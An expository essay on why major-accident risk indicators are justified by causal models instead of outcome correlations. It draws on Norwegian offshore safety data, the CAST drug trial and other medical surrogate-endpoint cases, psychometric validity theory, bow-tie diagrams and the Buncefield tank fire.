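# Justifying risk indicators by causal models instead of outcome correlations

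## Why justify a risk indicator without showing that it predicts accidents?

A risk indicator is a measurable quantity that people treat as a sign of how likely or how severe a future harm is. Oil companies, for example, count the safety valves that fail a test, the hours of overdue maintenance and the number of gas leaks to get some warning of an explosion. The usual way to justify an indicator is by outcome correlation, a statistical association between the indicator and recorded harms or near misses. The count of failed valves would be justified this way if sites with many failed valves went on to have more explosions than sites with few.

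The worst accidents are so rare that safety engineers can hardly ever check whether an indicator predicts them. They instead give a causal justification, arguing that the indicator is valid because a model shows how the thing it measures contributes to the harm. For example, a shutdown valve that sticks will let a leak keep feeding a fire, so more stuck valves mean more risk, even if there hasn't been a fire yet. People who test AI systems for dangerous capabilities now reason in much the same way about catastrophes that have never occurred. The practice is older in oil and gas, and Norway's offshore industry has left a good record of the arguments about it.

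### Validity, reliability and the trouble with "leading"

An indicator is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliable if repeated measurements of the same thing agree. "Indicator blues", a booklet by Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, illustrates the difference with a thermometer that always reads 10°C too high. The thermometer is reliable but useless for deciding whether someone has a fever. Comparing it with a better thermometer would reveal the error. An indicator of major-accident risk can't be checked this way, because nobody can observe the risk itself.

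Safety specialists also sort indicators into leading ones, which are measured before harm occurs (such as the share of safety valves that fail a test), and lagging ones, which count what has already gone wrong (such as injuries per million hours worked). The distinction is hard to apply. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, found that two influential documents, a British government guide and the Baker panel's report on the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, both used the terms inconsistently. In the British guide, an alarm that fails during a routine test is leading under the formal definition, but lagging under the guide's remark that lagging indicators measure outcomes. A gas leak can also be classed either way, because it happens after the pipework fails but before any explosion. Hopkins concluded that the label mattered little, as long as the indicator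 measured how well the plant's controls were working.

### Too few accidents to count

Hopkins argues that an indicator should count events that happen often enough to give a meaningful rate. A whole industry may have enough deaths in a year for a fatality rate, while a single site can go many years without a death. He advises the site to move back along the chain of events that precede an accident, but only as far as it needs to find events that happen often enough.

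Even a national industry can have too few major accidents to test whether an indicator predicts them. Havtil (2026), in its yearly report on risk levels, records no major accident on a Norwegian offshore facility since 1990 (it treats helicopter crashes separately). When every year has zero accidents, the correlation between accidents and an indicator cannot be calculated. Thirty-five years without an accident also rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only rates higher than about one every twelve years.

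The Norwegian regulator asked SINTEF, a research institute, what evidence people offer for a risk indicator when they have not shown that it predicts accidents. Kilskar and Øien (2015) answered in *Indikatorer på HMS i høyrisikoindustri* with a review of the literature from 2009 onwards, and distinguished three kinds of evidence. Researchers can correlate the indicator with something that lies between it and the accident, such as near misses. They can use a risk model whose logic links the indicator to accidents. Or they can analyse a past accident and ask whether the indicator would have warned of it.

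Kilskar and Øien started from 174 documents and found 72 that dealt with the validity, effects or reliability of indicators. Of these, 49 touched on the link between indicators and major-accident risk, and 17 supported their claims about it with a study or a concrete example. Only three had the link as their main subject, and two of those were a master's thesis and the conference paper based on it. The third was a draft literature review, which said that indicators offered some insight into safety but that empirical studies were needed to confirm this. Kilskar and Øien concluded that demonstrated relationships between indicators and major-accident risk were lacking, and that they could not recommend any indicator or type of indicator as especially valid.

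### What a correlation with gas leaks can offer

Oil and gas leaks are the usual stand-in for major accidents offshore. They can lead to fires and explosions, and they used to be common: *On the analysis of hydrocarbon leaks in the Norwegian offshore industry* (Vinnem, 2010) analyses about 175 from a single decade. *Analysis of root causes of major hazard precursors (hydrocarbon leaks)* (Vinnem, Hestad and colleagues, 2010) is the most thorough attempt to find what correlates with leaks, following several inconclusive ones. It used linear regression to compare the number of leaks with injury figures, noise levels, safety equipment test results and more than 28,000 questionnaires, which offshore workers filled in during four surveys between 2002 and 2008. The questionnaires covered management, planning, the use of procedures, competence and the time people had for their tasks, which researchers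 call safety climate.

The main finding was that several of the safety-climate factors correlated with leaks. Among the measures of barriers (the devices, procedures and human actions meant to stop an accident or limit its consequences), only the number of emergency shutdown valves that failed their tests had a significant correlation with leaks. Serious injuries, dropped objects and the age of the platform had no significant correlation with leaks. Noise did, which the researchers thought could be explained in several ways.

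Other studies give the safety-climate result some support. Kilskar and Øien describe a 2014 study of a large Norwegian oil company, by Bergh and colleagues, in which a psychosocial indicator drawn from the yearly staff survey was the only one with a large influence on the variation in leaks. Kongsvik and colleagues wrote in 2010 that correlations between safety climate and safety performance were moderate, weak or absent, but published significant correlations of their own a year later. This evidence is respectable by the standards of the field, but it concerns leaks. The step from leaks to explosions rests on the common knowledge that a spark can ignite leaked gas, and no one established it by correlation. Even the most statistical work on major accidents therefore relies on a causal argument when it uses leaks as a stand-in.

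Shutdown valves close after a leak has started, to cut off the supply, so a faulty one should make leaks bigger but not more frequent. Platforms with more valve failures nevertheless have more leaks, most likely because poor maintenance causes both. Havtil's booklet gives a well-known example of this kind of correlation, in which ice cream sales and murders in New York rise together because both go up in hot weather. Valve failures are worth monitoring because a stuck valve lets a small leak become a large one, but the correlation with the number of leaks does not test that reason. A fire detector or a sprinkler valve might likewise be vital to survival and have no correlation with leaks. Dropping every indicator that failed to correlate would therefore exclude much of the equipment that matters once a leak has begun.

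A more practical difficulty is that as the industry gets better at preventing leaks, there are fewer data for validating an indicator by correlation. Vinnem and Røed (2012) counted an average of 14 leaks a year for 2008 to 2011. Havtil counted five in 2025 above the reporting threshold of 0.1 kilograms per second, all in the smallest size class. Near misses of all kinds with the potential for a major accident fell from 120 in 2002 to between 30 and 40 a year recently, and Havtil warns that this decline has made its combined indicator more sensitive to yearly fluctuations.

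### The injury rate, a convenient measure of something else

Companies have always had plenty of data on falls, cuts and crushed fingers, and for a long time many people took a low injury rate as a sign that a site was safe in every respect.

The explosion at Texas City on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. Hopkins recounts that the refinery's recordable injury rate had been one third of the industry average, and that it had improved so much in 2004 that BP made an extra payment to the whole workforce. Three people died at the site that year, but the official injury rate leaves out deaths. BP also counted spills and other losses of containment at the refinery, which had risen from 399 to 607 in two years, but bonuses did not depend on them. Five years later the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed eleven people. Skogdalen (2011), in *Risk Management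 in the Oil and Gas Industry*, notes that BP officials had visited the rig that day to praise seven years without personnel injuries.

These stories prove less than people tend to think, because refineries with good injury records that did not explode get little attention, and there must be many of them. *Monitoring major accident risk in offshore oil and gas activities* (Thorsen and Njå, 2014) reports a broader check. Thorsen had compared injury and fatality rates at some of the world's largest oil and gas companies from 2008 to 2011 and found no correlation between them. This is better evidence than anecdotes, but it covers only four years. A fatality rate is also a poor guide to the risk of explosions, because most deaths at work come from the same everyday hazards as most injuries.

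The stronger reason to distrust the injury rate is Hopkins's, and it is causal. Falls, trips and vehicle accidents are hazards to individuals and have little to do with what goes on inside the pipes. At Texas City the operators pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out, while faulty instruments hid the rising level from them. A campaign for handrails and safety boots would not have touched any part of that sequence. Hopkins points out that no one in the airline industry would judge the safety of flights by how often staff lose working time to injury. (Bellamy, in a 2015 paper, disputes so sharp a separation: for one and the same hazard, she argues, minor and major accidents do go together.)

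Hopkins warns that once money depends on an indicator, managers have a reason to manipulate it. If a bonus depends on how many people have completed a safety course, a manager can earn it most easily by shortening the course, and can do so with a clear conscience. Equipment failure rates are harder to manipulate without outright dishonesty, which is one reason Hopkins prefers to count failures where there are enough of them.

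### Indicators that come out of a model

If the objection to the injury rate is that it measures nothing on the path to an explosion, the obvious remedy is to derive indicators from that path. *Building Safety indicators* (Øien, Utne and Herrera, 2011) reserves the term "risk indicator" for a measure derived this way, from a risk model. The model includes a condition that affects the risk of an accident, and the indicator measures that condition. A "safety indicator" is a measure chosen because someone assumes it matters for safety, or because it correlates with some record of safety. Most other writers call both "risk indicators", which is more convenient, but the difference in origin is worth keeping in mind.

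An example with invented figures shows what a model adds. Suppose that a platform has one serious leak every ten years, that its shutdown valve fails to close one time in a hundred, and that a leak the valve fails to stop ignites one time in twenty. Multiplying these rates gives one explosion every 20,000 years. If tests then show the valve failing two times in a hundred, the estimated risk doubles to one explosion every 10,000 years. The valve test is therefore an indicator with a definite effect on the estimated risk, and the calculation uses no record of explosions. Real models have many more branches and are often drawn as bow-tie diagrams, which show the causes of an accident on one side and its consequences on the other.

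*Development of new models and methods* (Øien, Tinmannsvik and colleagues, 2010) identifies the advantage of a risk model. It deals with potential accidents, so the rarity of real ones does not matter, "except with respect to uncertainty and credibility". That exception is large, because if the one-in-twenty figure for ignition is wrong, or if gas can reach a flame by a route missing from the model, the platform's accident record will not show the error for a very long time.

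The models are also incomplete. Øien, Utne and Herrera observed that risk analyses cover mainly technical equipment, so few indicators of training, staffing or management were connected to a model, and their relation to the level of risk remained unclear. Safety climate, which has the best correlations in the findings on gas leaks, also has the least developed models. Many regulators and companies use no model at all. SINTEF's *Methodology for monitoring safety level development in and around Seveso establishments*, a proposal for sites that handle dangerous chemicals, acknowledges that its indicators are not based on a risk model.

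An indicator based on a good model still does not forecast accidents. Kilskar and Øien cite Robertson, who in 2012 called it a common misunderstanding to expect a leading indicator to predict a particular accident, and advised people not even to try. Robertson thought people could instead monitor conditions that everyone recognises as precursors of accidents, such as untested barriers, badly maintained equipment and out-of-date procedures. A causal justification makes a similarly modest claim about how much a condition adds to the risk, since a platform with bad valves can run for decades without a fire.

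### Must anyone demonstrate the cause?

Experts disagree about how much proof a risk indicator needs, and Havtil's booklet describes the disagreement without settling it. Some hold that an indicator of major-accident risk must have a demonstrated causal relation to what it is supposed to measure. Others think it is enough to show, or even assume, that the relation is strong, provided that the numbers are large enough to document a trend over time.

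Both positions have drawbacks. The further back in the chain of causes an indicator lies, the earlier its warning and the weaker its link to any accident, so a strict demand for proof tends to favour measures that change only when things have already gone badly wrong. Havtil quotes the philosopher Carveth Read, who thought it better to be vaguely right than exactly wrong, and this has some appeal for a regulator that wants companies to stay on the safe side. But an unchecked assumption can also be wrong, as the one behind the injury rate was for many years, and Havtil concedes in the booklet that a company that ignores scientific standards may build a safety system that does harm. The proviso in the more lenient position is a further weakness, now that the whole Norwegian sector has only five leaks in a year.

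Norwegian regulations require companies to have indicators for changes and trends in major-accident risk, so they cannot wait for experts to agree on what makes such an indicator valid. There is no general agreement on this, according to a booklet on the requirement.

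## What must be true for a causal model to justify an indicator?

Psychologists faced much the same problem in the 1950s, because nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly either. They usually validated a test by giving it to a group of people and correlating the scores with an independent measure of what the test was meant to predict, called the criterion. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, point out that this is enough for some purposes. An employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as scores on a block test predict something the employer does care about. Psychologists call this kind of validity criterion validity. Safety researchers test a risk indicator for it when they correlate the indicator with accidents.

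The method fails when every available criterion is doubtful. Cronbach and Meehl imagine checking a test of rigid personality against a psychiatrist's ratings. In their example, the psychiatrist rated an easy-going patient as rigid because the patient had straightened a desk blotter. The rating may be no better than the test, and the search for a better criterion to check the rating against could go on for ever.

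Their alternative is construct validity, which depends on whether a pattern of results fits a theory of the trait. In their main example, scores on a test of proneness to anxiety correlate with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam, and with how tense their friends think they are. Patients with an anxiety disorder score higher than other patients. The scores have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes it unlikely that the test measures academic ambition. None of these results is the criterion, but together they are good evidence that the test measures proneness to anxiety. People came to accept the thermometer in a similar way. They first trusted the mercury column because it roughly agreed with their sense of touch, then found that it gave more regular results than touch did, and eventually had a theory of heat that explained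 why. The drawback is that the same results test both the measure and the theory, so when two measures of the same trait fail to correlate as expected, a researcher can't tell whether the problem is one of the measures or the idea of the trait.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. On this account, a thermometer is valid because heat makes mercury expand, and it would be valid even if nobody had ever compared it with anything. *Validity and truth*, by the same three psychologists, separates the question of what it means for a test to be valid from the question of how anyone could know that it is. Correlations are one kind of evidence among others for answering the second question.

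By this definition, a valve test is a valid measure of whether valves stick, because a sticking valve causes a failed test. The risk of an explosion doesn't cause a failed test, so the test isn't a valid measure of risk. A sticking valve would also contribute to an explosion if there were a leak, but the causal account of validity covers only the link from the valve to the score and leaves out the link from the valve to the harm. A measure can therefore be valid even if what it measures has no bearing on the harm, as with a survey of how employees feel about the canteen.

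### Four claims

A causal justification therefore needs a claim about each of these links. The measurement claim is that the indicator tracks the condition it names, and the connection claim is that the condition affects the harm. The justification also needs a coverage claim, because an accident can usually happen in several ways. This claim is that the pathways in the model (the sequences of events leading from a source of danger to a harm) account for enough of the risk. Finally, it needs a stability claim, that the relation persists as people and systems change, because people use current indicators to make decisions about the future.

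Any one of the claims can be false while the others are true. Take the share of a platform's shutdown valves that fail to close when technicians test them:

- Measurement fails if the technicians work each valve back and forth before the test, which frees it. The valves pass, although they would have stuck in an emergency.
- Connection fails if the pipes beyond the valves already hold enough gas to destroy the platform. The test then gives an accurate account of valves that make no difference to the fire.
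- Coverage fails if most explosions would start some other way, such as a collision with a ship.
- Stability fails if a new well brings up sand, which can jam a valve within weeks of a successful test. The same test result now goes with a higher risk than it did last year.

The invented platform can illustrate the effect of poor coverage. Valve failures there led to one explosion every 20,000 years, or one every 10,000 years once the valve was twice as likely to fail. Suppose that ship collisions also cause an explosion once every 1,000 years. Doubling the valve's chance of failure then raises the total from 1/1,000 + 1/20,000, or 0.00105 explosions a year, to 1/1,000 + 1/10,000, or 0.0011, an increase of about 5 per cent. The valve test and the reasoning about valves are sound, but a manager who used the test to judge the platform's overall risk would be badly misled, whether the result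 was good or bad.

How much coverage an indicator needs depends on its use. An engineer can decide which valve to repair with little coverage. Boards are usually the ones who ask for a single number, and they need broad coverage to tell whether the platform is getting safer.

Øien and colleagues recommend deriving indicators from a risk model. This makes the connection claim explicit, but any of the four claims could still be false.

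### What a causal model adds to a correlation

A causal model lets people work out what will happen if they change something. A correlation is not enough for this, as the statistician Thomas Fleming explained in a talk included in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). Doctors can use a measure that merely correlates with the outcome to detect a disease or judge how a patient is likely to fare. But if they want to choose a treatment by its effect on the measure, the measure must lie on the causal path to the outcome.

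Fleming's examples show that an indicator can correlate with a better outcome even when raising it doesn't improve the outcome. Pregnant women with HIV who have a high count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are much less likely to infect their babies, but raising the mother's count with interleukin-2 late in pregnancy has no effect on transmission. In a trial with kidney patients, every ten-point rise in haematocrit (the share of red cells in the blood) was associated with a 30 per cent lower risk of death. Based on that association, a high dose of the drug epogen should have saved lives, because it raised haematocrit by nearly ten points more than the standard dose did. But the death rate was 30 per cent higher on the high dose.

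Like the doctor choosing a treatment, safety managers usually read indicators to decide what to fix. If failed valves and gas leaks on Norwegian platforms are correlated only because poor maintenance causes both, replacing the valves without improving maintenance would not reduce the leaks.

A causal model can also apply to a system that has no accident history. Cronbach and Meehl observe that a counsellor often has to predict how someone will behave in a situation for which nobody has calculated a correlation, and must then rely on general knowledge about anxiety. Similarly, an engineer with a new type of platform has no leaks to count yet and must rely on general knowledge about valves.

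Finally, people who know why an indicator works have some chance of noticing when it will stop working. Large reductions in LDL cholesterol on statins came to predict better survival. Researchers then tried adding torcetrapib, a drug that also raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol. Both cholesterol readings improved, but the company had to end the trial early because deaths, heart attacks and strokes increased. Fleming said he would ideally validate a measure separately for each class of drugs, and would be more willing to carry a result over from one class to another if both worked by the same mechanism. The same caution applies to the sand on the invented platform. An engineer who understands the valves can see the problem on the day the new well opens, before enough fires have happened to change the old correlation.

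All of this assumes that the model is right. In medicine, we can find out how often such models are right, because there are many patients and doctors can count deaths.

### Mechanisms and difference-making

Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argue that a causal claim in medicine needs evidence of both a mechanism by which the cause could produce the effect and difference-making. Difference-making means that the effect varies with the cause, as when treated patients recover more often than untreated ones. One of their examples is Ignaz Semmelweis, who showed that antiseptic procedures would reduce childbed fever. Doctors rejected his finding, arguably because they had no germ theory to explain it. Russo and Williamson also argue that a correlation without a plausible mechanism is likely to be spurious, like the one between storks and births.

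The thesis is a problem for anyone who wants to justify an indicator of catastrophes. The safety engineer has a mechanism but no evidence of difference-making for the catastrophe as a whole. If the strong form of the thesis is right, the engineer can't establish the causal claim.

Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, rejects the thesis that a causal claim needs evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism. He thinks the Semmelweis story shows that the thesis is dangerous, since mothers and babies died while doctors waited for an explanation. Doctors also used aspirin for a century before anyone identified how it relieves pain. Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, concluded that the thesis was ambiguous and that only two weaker versions of it deserved support. Williamson replied to Howick that the thesis requires only evidence that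 some suitable mechanism exists, and that a randomised trial could itself supply this evidence. His reply makes the thesis easier to accept in medicine, but it does not help the engineer, who has no trial.

Howick also holds that a mechanism can sometimes be enough, without a trial, to show that a treatment works. He requires a chain of inference from the treatment to something patients care about, such as living longer, and the chain has to include every relevant mechanism and what the treatment does to each. Without that chain, he does not count even a true description of a mechanism as evidence that the treatment works.

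Such chains often break. The body is complicated enough that researchers miss mechanisms, and those they do know may behave unexpectedly under treatment. Howick cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition doctors prescribe them for. He therefore proposes two requirements. Researchers must have identified the mechanisms linking the treatment to the outcome and established how they behave under treatment. They must also have explicitly accounted for mechanisms being complex and probabilistic, so that one effect of a treatment may cancel another. In the terms used for risk indicators, these requirements are mostly connection and coverage.

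Even a mechanism and a correlation together don't guarantee that a causal model is right. Hormone replacement therapy seemed to protect women from heart disease, and the plausible explanation was that oestrogen lowered blood fats, widened blood vessels and reduced clotting. One study followed 2,656 women who took hormones and 3,437 who did not for ten years or more, and found that those who took them had lower death rates from everything except cancer. A randomised trial in 2002 then suggested that the therapy made women more likely to die of heart disease and stroke. Some researchers now argue that it protects women in their fifties and harms older ones. The earlier studies had already found that women who did not take hormones were also more likely to be murdered. Oestrogen can hardly explain that, so the two groups must have differed in other ways.

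### The CAST trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the classic case of a sensible causal argument that led to deaths. Many survivors of a heart attack have premature beats, in which the lower chambers of the heart contract too early. Several studies had found a higher risk of death in patients with frequent premature beats, however well their hearts pumped (Maloney, 1989, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*). Doctors assumed that these beats could set off the fatal rhythms behind many sudden deaths, and that a drug that stopped the beats would therefore save lives. Two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, were already on the market, and their manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 people in the United States were taking them.

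CAST enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Doctors first gave each patient encainide, flecainide or moricizine and checked with a portable heart monitor whether the beats went away. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered this phase by the end of March 1989, and a drug had suppressed the beats in 1,727 of them. Only these patients, whose indicator a drug had already improved, went on to the main comparison, in which the investigators randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo.

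After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of the 725 on placebo. The drugs multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. The safety board, which had not expected this, had the investigators stop both drugs in April 1989. The final count in Journal Watch (1991) was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, accounted for 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo. The investigators continued with moricizine until it too proved dangerous. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, against 3 of 660 without it.

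The measurement claim held, since the monitors correctly showed that the drugs suppressed the premature beats, but coverage failed. Encainide and flecainide slow the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) explains that in muscle that is short of blood, a slowed signal can circle back and set off a dangerous rhythm. The drugs probably opened this second pathway to sudden death while closing the first, and counting premature beats did not reveal it. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* cites a later analysis of the CAST patients that supports this explanation. The drugs multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 after the type of heart attack that tends to leave more muscle alive but short of blood, and by only 1.7 after the other main type.

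The connection claim is still unsettled. Premature beats may contribute to sudden death, or they may only be a sign of a damaged heart, and CAST could not distinguish these possibilities because the drugs also had another effect. Stability failed because of the missing pathway. Fewer premature beats were associated with a lower risk before treatment, but no longer were once patients took the drugs.

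Doctors could have known about the second pathway. Maloney mentions that the drugs' official labelling already included the risk that they could make heart rhythms worse in some patients, though advertisements in medical journals had played this down. Doctors left this known danger out of their model because they took it to be small.

Doctors would not have learned from ordinary clinical experience that the drugs were harmful. Across the CAST trials, patients whose abnormal heartbeats were easy to suppress had about a third fewer deaths and cardiac arrests from disturbed rhythms than patients whose beats were hard to suppress, even after adjustment for other differences between the groups. A doctor who compared these groups would have seen that patients did better when their beats were easily suppressed, and would have gone on prescribing. Only a comparison with a placebo group showed that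 the same patients would have done better still without the drugs.

CAST was not just bad luck. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* (Lane and Tinker, 2017) describes a trial of d-sotalol, which acts on the heart differently from the drugs in CAST. That trial also ended early, with deaths among 5.0 per cent of patients on the drug and 3.1 per cent of those on placebo.

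### A case where the mechanism was enough

Mechanistic reasoning also has successes, and Howick describes one. A large goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland in the neck, can press on the windpipe and make breathing difficult. Good evidence already showed that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe. A smaller obstruction lets more air through, so radiotherapy should help these patients breathe. Researchers tested this in a clinical trial and reported in 2008 that it did. Howick thinks the result was so predictable that one might question whether the trial was ethical.

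The argument about goitres is much shorter than the one about heartbeats, with only one step between shrinking the goitre and benefiting the patient. Besides a mechanism, it relied on comparative studies, which had established that radiotherapy shrinks the goitre and had looked for harmful side effects. CAST's rationale lacked that check for side effects. The doubtful parts of the goitre argument had therefore been tested, although nobody had tested the whole causal chain.

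Sudden cardiac death is a similar case. An implanted defibrillator uses an electric shock to stop the fatal rhythm itself, without suppressing premature beats. *Improved survival with an implanted defibrillator in patients with coronary disease* (1996) compared the device with conventional treatment in 196 high-risk heart attack survivors and found that more of those with the device survived. When an intervention acts so close to the death it is meant to prevent, the causal model is less likely to be missing a pathway. The same is true when a measure is close to the outcome. Fleming, who remarks that "surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least", cites an analysis of 18 colon cancer trials in which treatments improved survival in proportion to how much they reduced the return of the cancer.

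Howick's conditions are probably easier to meet for the hardware on a platform than for a patient, because people designed the hardware. Engineers can look at the drawings to find out what a shutdown valve is connected to, and can close the valve to see what happens. Doctors have no such drawings for a human heart. But this advantage doesn't extend to the people who run the platform, because the drawings don't show what they do, such as freeing a valve before testing it.

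## How does a bow-tie diagram turn safety barriers into indicators?

A bow-tie diagram shows an accident's causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and the safety barriers on the lines between them. A site can test each barrier, and the barrier's place on the path to the accident is the reason for testing it. A bow-tie is therefore a convenient way to write down the causal justification for a set of indicators.

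### Building the diagram

The steps below follow *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, a handbook from two industry bodies, the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) and the Energy Institute (EI). The example is a tank that a pipeline fills with petrol.

1. Start with the hazard, which here is a large quantity of petrol.
2. Put the top event in the middle. This is the moment when people lose control of the hazard, such as the tank overflowing. Nobody has been hurt yet.
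3. List the threats on the left. Each of them could cause the top event by itself. The pipeline might deliver more petrol than the tank has room for, or an operator might send a delivery to the wrong tank.
4. List the consequences on the right, such as an explosion or polluted groundwater.
5. Draw the barriers. Prevention barriers go between the threats and the top event. The tank has two, an alarm that tells an operator to stop the flow and a trip that closes the inlet valve automatically. Mitigation barriers go between the top event and the consequences. One example is a bund, a wall around the tank that holds spilled petrol.
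6. Add the conditions that could weaken each barrier, which CCPS and EI call degradation factors, and the measures against them. The trip's switch may corrode, for instance, so technicians inspect it.

A barrier has to be effective, independent of the other barriers and auditable, but the measures in the last step don't have to meet this standard. Inspecting a switch does not stop the flow of petrol, so the inspection belongs under the trip rather than beside it as a separate barrier. CCPS and EI warn that people often draw such measures as extra barriers, which makes the tank look better protected than it is.

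The method also assumes that somebody has already identified the hazards by other means. If the team drawing the diagram doesn't think of a threat, or leaves one out when copying from an earlier analysis, the diagram will have no barriers or indicators for it.

### A fault tree joined to an event tree

Engineers already had two diagrams for the same purpose, the fault tree and the event tree. A fault tree works backwards from an event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. It joins the failures with AND gates, where all of them have to happen, and OR gates, where any one is enough. An event tree works forwards from an event and splits at each barrier into a branch where the barrier works and one where it fails. If you turn a fault tree for the overflowing tank on its side and attach an event tree that starts from the overflow, you get something close to a bow-tie.

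A bow-tie diagram does not show most of its underlying logic. CCPS and EI explain that each barrier represents an AND gate, because the accident continues only if there is a demand on the barrier and the barrier fails. Separate threats lead to the top event through an OR gate. The diagram also omits both the branches where a barrier stops the accident and factors, such as wind direction, that affect how severe the consequences are. CCPS and EI treat the bow-tie as qualitative, so anyone who calculates a risk from one is using the fault and event trees behind it.

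Suppose, with invented figures, that a delivery threatens to overfill the tank once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year. The alarm fails to make the operator stop the flow one time in ten, and the automatic trip fails one time in a hundred. If the two fail independently, the frequency of the top event is

0.1 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 0.0001 a year,

or one overflow every 10,000 years. On the other side of the diagram, if one overflow in ten leads to an explosion, there is an explosion every 100,000 years. A second threat would have its own line and its own frequency, which the engineer would add to the first.

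### Two indicators for each barrier

A site can check whether people are looking after a barrier and whether the barrier works. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the Chemical Industries Association, gives the most detailed instructions for measuring both. Hopkins criticised this guide's use of "leading" and "lagging". HSE's idea of a control is broader than a bow-tie barrier and includes things like staff competence, but the reasoning is the same.

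In HSE's worked example, a site with two groups of 80 tanks receives most of its chemicals by ship. HSE chose to measure the upkeep of instruments and alarms by the percentage of tests and the percentage of repairs that technicians complete on schedule. To measure whether the equipment works, it chose the number of instruments and alarms that fail, either in use or during a test. HSE decided against counting overfilled tanks as well, because the count of failures would already include the faults that cause overfilling. It also decided against counting fires caused by faulty electrical equipment, because they should be too rare for the count to be of much use.

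Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) applies the same idea to bow-ties. The CAA's *How to develop a bowtie risk assessment model* recommends an activity indicator, which measures whether a control is in place, and an outcome indicator, which counts events that have already happened. One control in the guidance is using standard radio phrases to keep aircraft from entering a runway by mistake. Outcome indicators cover accidents and lesser events, such as a pilot taking a wrong turn on the way to the runway.

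The two measures are more useful together, because a mismatch between them can point to a problem. If upkeep is poor but the control works well, HSE suspects that the site is measuring the wrong activity. For example, a site might count how many people have completed induction training when it should check whether they can do a particular job. If upkeep is on target but the control still fails, the control is probably ineffective. HSE is in effect using outcome correlation on a small scale, where failures are common enough to count. This can show that maintenance keeps the trip working, but not that a working trip prevents explosions.

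### When two barriers share a gauge

For the petrol tank, the two indicators for the trip could be the share of its tests that technicians carry out on time and the share it fails. If the trip's failure rate rises from 1% to 5%, the expected frequency of an overflow rises from 0.0001 to 0.0005 a year, or one every 2,000 years. The model also shows that the trip deserves more attention than the alarm. If the alarm's failure rate rose by the same four percentage points, from 10% to 14%, the frequency would rise only to 0.00014 a year.

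Multiplying the failure rates is correct only if the barriers fail independently. Now suppose that the alarm and the trip both take their reading from one gauge, which fails on 0.005 of demands, or one in 200. When the gauge fails, neither barrier can work. When it doesn't, the barriers fail as before. The frequency is now

0.1 × (0.005 + 0.995 × 1/10 × 1/100) ≈ 0.0006 a year,

about six times the original figure, and the gauge accounts for more than four fifths of it. If technicians test the trip by sending it an artificial signal, they bypass the gauge, and the test results stay exactly as they were.

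| Arrangement | Trip tests failed | Overflows a year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent barriers | 1 in 100 | 0.0001 |
| Independent barriers | 5 in 100 | 0.0005 |
| Shared gauge | 1 in 100 | 0.0006 |
| Shared gauge | 5 in 100 | 0.0010 |

Including the gauge in every test of either barrier would not solve the problem. Technicians would find the trip failing about 1.5 times in 100 and the alarm about 10.5 times in 100. Both figures would be accurate, but an engineer who multiplied them would get about 0.00016 overflows a year, roughly a quarter of the true frequency, because the calculation ignores that many of these failures happen together. Testing one barrier at a time cannot reveal this, so somebody has to know about the shared gauge and put it in the fault tree as a separate event with its own indicator.

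### The Buncefield fire

Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, was much like the tank in the example. The official account of the depot's explosion is *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, the regulators responsible for major accident hazards in England and Wales. The tank had a gauge that displayed the petrol level in the control room and a separate high-level switch that was meant to sound an alarm and shut off the pipelines.

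At 3.05 am on 11 December 2005, the gauge stuck while petrol was still flowing into the tank. The control room had three alarms set at different levels, but all relied on the gauge and none went off. The switch didn't work either. Petrol began to spill from the roof at 5.37 and formed a cloud of vapour about 360 metres across. The cloud exploded just after six, when more than 250,000 litres had escaped, and the fire lasted five days. More than 40 people were injured, but nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday.

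Drawing the three alarms as three barriers would have repeated the mistake in the example. If each alarm failed one time in ten, the three together would seem to fail one time in a thousand. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank came back from maintenance on 31 August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. They did not enter these faults in the electronic defect log, and the operations manager didn't know how often they happened. A count of stuck gauges would have been a valid indicator that took little effort to collect, and a correct fault tree would have given the site a reason to keep that count.

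The switch is a harder case, because it had its own sensor, independent of the gauge. According to HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites*, technicians test this kind of switch by moving a lever or plate that simulates a high level of liquid. They must then return it to the correct position and lock it there with a special padlock. The contractor's staff at Buncefield apparently thought the padlock only prevented tampering, and did not fit it. Without the padlock, the lever could stay in a position that disabled the switch after a test, or fall into that position later.

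Testing the switch could therefore disable it. If technicians tested it on schedule and it passed each time, both recommended indicators would show good results even though the barrier no longer worked. IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, notes that maintenance tests showed the switch working, but the operating staff said it didn't. The measurement claim was false, and a better diagram would probably not have helped, because nobody at the site knew what the padlock was for.

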